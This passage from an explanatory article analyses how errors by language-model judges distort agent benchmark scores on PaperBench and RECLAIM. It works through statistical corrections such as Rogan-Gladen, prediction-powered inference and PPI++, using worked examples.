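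The most likely explanation is that the false-positive rate depends on the submission. A judge can easily mark a requirement as failed when no code for it exists, but may wrongly pass code that is nearly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wrongly passes 30% of near misses and 1% of requirements the agent never attempted. If 55% of the failed leaves in JudgeEval are near misses, the judge's false-positive rate on JudgeEval is 17%. If only 5% of a weak agent's failed leaves are near misses, the same judge's false-positive rate on that agent's work is 2.5%.

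The judge might instead be harsh everywhere. A false-positive rate of 3% and a recall of 0.69 also give a balanced accuracy of 0.83, so JudgeEval's published figures don't rule this out. Under either explanation, the 17% rate is wrong for these agents.

If near misses cause the judge's false positives, its false-positive rate may rise as agents improve, because better agents leave fewer gaps and write more code that almost works. Some of the apparent progress from one generation of agents to the next would then be judge error. Experts could test this by labeling submissions from a weak agent and a strong one and comparing the judge's false-positive rates on the two sets.

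### How uncertain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 21.0% came almost entirely from Code Development leaves. The model scored 35.4% on those leaves and less than 2% on each of the other two types. If each type had the same weight in every paper, Code Development would need about 58% of the total weight to produce that score, and would have supplied about 20.5 of the 21 points.

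The judge was least reliable on these leaves, with an F1 of 0.72. As a rough guide, suppose it had a recall of 0.72 on Claude's code. The true Code Development score then depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | True Code Development score | True Replication Score |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (as many errors on fails as on passes) | 17% | about 10% |
| 5% (the most that o3-mini's low scores allow) | 45% | about 27% |

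Claude's code was probably in between, since it had more near misses than o3-mini's but was less complete than some JudgeEval submissions, which started from the original authors' code. The published score could therefore be twice the true score or several points too low. Labeling a sample of Claude's submissions would narrow this range, but labeling more JudgeEval submissions would not.

### How many RECLAIM runs succeeded

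The human labels in RECLAIM cover the agents' own runs, so error rates don't have to come from other material. Salunkhe and colleagues don't report how many runs the humans passed, but the auditor's 73 passes and F1 of 0.82 limit the possible range.

F1 is twice the number of shared passes divided by the sum of the auditor's passes and the humans' passes. The number of shared passes is therefore 0.41 × (73 + the humans' passes). It can't exceed the auditor's 73 passes or the humans' own total, so the human total must lie between about 51 and 105. These are some of the combinations that fit:

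| Passed by humans | Passed by both | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Recall | False-positive rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 22 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.4% | 13% |
| 61 | 55 | 18 | 6 | 0.90 | 5.4% | 15% |
| 73 | 60 | 13 | 13 | 0.82 | 4.0% | 18% |
| 90 | 67 | 6 | 23 | 0.74 | 2.0% | 23% |
| 105 | 73 | 0 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.0% | 26% |

If the human grades are correct, the published success rate of 18% is therefore consistent with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 26%. This range is wider than the 95% confidence interval for 73 successes in 400 runs, which is about 14% to 22%. The middle rows are more plausible than the extremes, because the first row holds only if the auditor never misses a success and the last only if it never passes a failure. The auditor's design gives reasons to expect both kinds of error.

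Some of RECLAIM's findings hold anywhere in this range. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 14 of the 34 papers with released code, data and trained models, but on only 4 of the 33 without released code. The auditor's mistakes alone are unlikely to explain this gap. For the true success rates to be about equal, the auditor would have had to make about ten mistakes that widened the gap, by wrongly passing runs in the first group or wrongly failing runs in the second. An F1 of 0.82 implies only 22 to 32 mistakes in the whole study, so at least 30% of them would have had to widen the gap, although these 67 runs are only 17% of the total.

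### When the ranking survives

If the judge has the same error rates on every agent, the ranking stays the same as long as recall exceeds the false-positive rate, but the gaps between scores shrink. A judge with a recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.17 gives agents with true scores of 30% and 20% observed scores of 37% and 30%. Detecting this smaller gap takes almost three times as many independent items as detecting the true gap.

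Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Take two agents that the judge recognizes equally well when they succeed, with a recall of 0.83, but whose failures it does not catch equally often:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 30% | 25% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Observed score | 28% | 32% |

With equal recall, the better agent stays ahead as long as:

extra false-positive rate on B × (1 − B's true score) < (recall − false-positive rate on A) × (A's true score − B's true score)

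In the example, the left side is 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075 and the right side is 0.78 × 0.05 = 0.039, so the order reverses. When both agents fail most items, the left side is close to the difference in false-positive rates, so a small difference in leniency can outweigh a real gap in ability.

The same reasoning applies to PaperBench. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were truly tied at 15%, the judge would have to wrongly pass Claude's failed leaves about nine percentage points more often than o1's to produce their published gap of 7.8 points. This is a large difference, though smaller than the one Fiedler measured between two models on biology questions. The 0.9-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash is much less secure, because a difference of one percentage point in the false-positive rate could explain it.

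An agent's setup can affect the score more than either kind of judge error. Starace and colleagues tested the agents with a setup that stopped them from finishing early and told them to work in small steps. Claude fell to 16.1% and o1 rose to 24.4%, which reversed their order.

Judge errors are especially likely to distort comparisons between agents and people, because the two probably fail in different ways. On three PaperBench papers, the best of three attempts by machine learning PhDs averaged 41.4% and o1 averaged 26.6%, a gap of 14.8 points. Suppose the judge had a recall of 0.83 on both, but a false-positive rate of 17% on the human submissions and 3% on o1's. The true scores would then be 37% and 29.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. If the judge had the same recall and false-positive rate on both, the true gap would be larger than the published one.

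In RECLAIM, the auditor passed 27 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 23 by Muse Spark 1.2, 13 by Qwen3.6-27B and 10 by MiniMax-M2.7. Four mistakes in DeepSeek's favor could explain its lead over Muse Spark. Mistakes are much less likely to explain its 17-run lead over MiniMax. If the auditor wrongly passed 13 runs and wrongly failed 13 others, closing that gap would take, for example, nine wrong passes for DeepSeek and eight wrong fails for MiniMax.

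### What the error bars leave out

PaperBench reports a score of 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 0.8 points, based on three repeats of the whole benchmark. The standard error reflects chance variation in both the agent's work and the judge's grading, but not errors the judge makes every time. If the judge gave every submission ten points too many, the standard error would still be 0.8. Thirty repeats would reduce it to about 0.25, but the score would still be ten points too high.

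The standard error also leaves out the choice of papers. Claude's average score on a single paper ranged from 5% to 41%. If we treat the 20 papers as a sample of similar ones, the standard error of its overall score is about 2.0 points. (The run-by-run scores that Starace and colleagues list for Claude average 19.8%, not 21.0%, so the headline figure may contain a small mistake as well.)

A gap between two scores can be large relative to its standard error and still come from judge error. GPT-4o scored 4.1% (standard error 0.1) and Gemini scored 3.2% (standard error 0.2), so the gap is about four times its standard error. The one-point difference in leniency mentioned above would still be enough to create it.

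*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested ordinary 95% confidence intervals in a simulation with 1,000 items, where the judge had a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30. The intervals almost never contained the true score, except at the few true scores where the judge's errors cancelled out. Intervals that corrected for the judge's errors and accounted for uncertainty in its error rates contained the true score about 95% of the time.

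### Two ways to correct a score

The simplest correction solves the first formula for the true score. It is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true score = (observed score − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Several recent papers apply this correction to language-model judges, including *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the scored items as on the expert-labeled items, but it allows the two sets to have different shares of true passes.

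Prediction-powered inference works with the judge's average error instead. It uses the same idea as the earlier budget calculations, in which expert grades on a random sample correct the judge's average:

corrected score = judge's average on the rest + (experts' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

This method assumes that the sample represents the submissions being scored. It doesn't need separate error rates, so it also works with Replication Scores and other grades that aren't pass-or-fail. A refined version called PPI++ starts from the experts' average and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is unreliable:

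corrected score = experts' average on the sample + weight × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

To compare the methods, suppose an agent makes 480 attempts. Experts and the judge both grade a random 80 of them, with these invented results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Expert fails | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Total | 21 | 59 | 80 |

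The judge grades the other 400 alone and passes 100 of them, or 25%. In the sample, it passes 13 of the 16 that should pass (a recall of 0.8125) and 8 of the 64 that should fail (a false-positive rate of 0.125). Correcting the 25% for these error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimated true pass rate of (0.25 − 0.125) ÷ (0.8125 − 0.125) = 18.2%.

The experts passed 20% of the sample and the judge passed 26.25%, so the judge's pass rate was 6.25 points too high. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this difference from the judge's 25% score, which gives 18.75%. For PPI++, the best weight in this example is about 0.47, which gives 0.20 + 0.47 × (0.25 − 0.2625) = 19.4%.

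| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 25.0% | 2.2 points, ignoring bias |
| The 80 expert grades alone | 20.0% | 4.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 18.2% | 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 18.8% | 4.6 points |
| PPI++ | 19.4% | 3.7 points |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes another method, the efficient influence function estimator. In the sample, 13 of the 21 attempts that the judge passed were real successes (62%), as were 3 of the 59 that it failed (5%). With pass-or-fail grades, the method applies these rates to the judge's 100 passes and 300 fails, which gives about 77 successes, or 19.3%. Fiedler notes that with such grades and large samples, this method is equivalent to PPI++.

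The raw pass rate has the smallest standard error but is the least accurate estimate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the 80 expert grades alone, because it divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which magnifies chance errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that, for a judge equally accurate on passes and fails, that accuracy must be above about 85% for the estimator to beat averaging the same number of expert grades, even when half the items truly pass and conditions are most favorable. A judge with 83% accuracy falls just short. The paper tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

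The correction removes bias when its assumption holds. When GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and a tenth of the human labels were used to measure its error rates, the correction brought the estimated win rates of all six chatbots closer to the true rates. It is useful mainly because the same labels could correct the scores of many agents, provided the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

### Which labels a correction needs

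Prediction-powered inference and Rogan-Gladen fail in different ways when the labels come from submissions unlike the agent's. If a judge has a recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.17 on every kind of submission, it will give an agent with a true score of 5% a score of about 20%. If the only labels come from a set like JudgeEval in which half the leaves pass, the judge and the experts both pass 50% of that set, so prediction-powered inference finds no average error and leaves the score at 20%. Rogan-Gladen recovers 5% because it uses the two error rates separately, and they are the same for the agent's submissions.

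The Rogan-Gladen correction gives o3-mini a score of −22% on PaperBench because it assumes the judge's false-positive rate from JudgeEval, which doesn't hold on PaperBench. Software can replace negative results with zero, but this hides a sign that the assumption is wrong. Neither method can correct PaperBench's scores without labels on the agents' own submissions.

A small number of such labels could help a lot. If the judge's error on a single submission typically varies by 8.6 points around its average, as in the earlier example with correlated mistakes, regrading ten submissions would measure that average to within about five points. At the $1,200 per submission that Starace and colleagues assume for an expert, this would cost $12,000 per agent. Ten regraded submissions per agent would not be enough to separate GPT-4o from Gemini, but they could show whether Claude's true score is nearer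 10% or 27%.

When few attempts succeed, it is particularly important to measure carefully how often a judge passes failed items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often two reviewers' comments on a paper were similar. A language model classified 65,704 pairs of comments. On a labeled set, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 other pairs as similar. The estimated false-positive rate is therefore about 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. If the model had marked 5% of all pairs as similar, the corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to about 5%, depending on the true false-positive rate.

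The researchers calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the error rates, to account for uncertainty in both. They had no labeled pairs in which both comments came from people, so they had to assume that the model's error rates were the same on such pairs as on the labeled ones. They describe this assumption as plausible but untested. Benchmark builders make the same kind of assumption when they use labels on one agent's work to correct another agent's score.

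### Correcting a comparison between two agents

Fiedler's tests on exam questions show what can happen when that assumption is wrong. The true answers were known, so Fiedler could check each method's estimate of how far Gemma 3 12B was ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
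| Raw judge verdicts | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates nearly doubled the false lead. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but greatly overstated its lead. With twice as many labels, the PPI++ interval narrowed to a range from 8.2 to 18.5 points, which excludes the true difference.

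On the mathematics answers, the judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.67 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two models were practically tied, but the correction with shared error rates put Qwen ahead, and the interval for the difference between their scores excluded zero. When two agents' scores are close, similar judge error rates are therefore not enough to justify using the same correction for both.

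When the judge is reasonably accurate on both models, Fiedler recommends PPI++ with separate labels for each. When the judge is poor or uneven, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favorable result. For PaperBench and RECLAIM, that means treating small gaps between agents as unresolved until experts have labeled enough of each agent's work.
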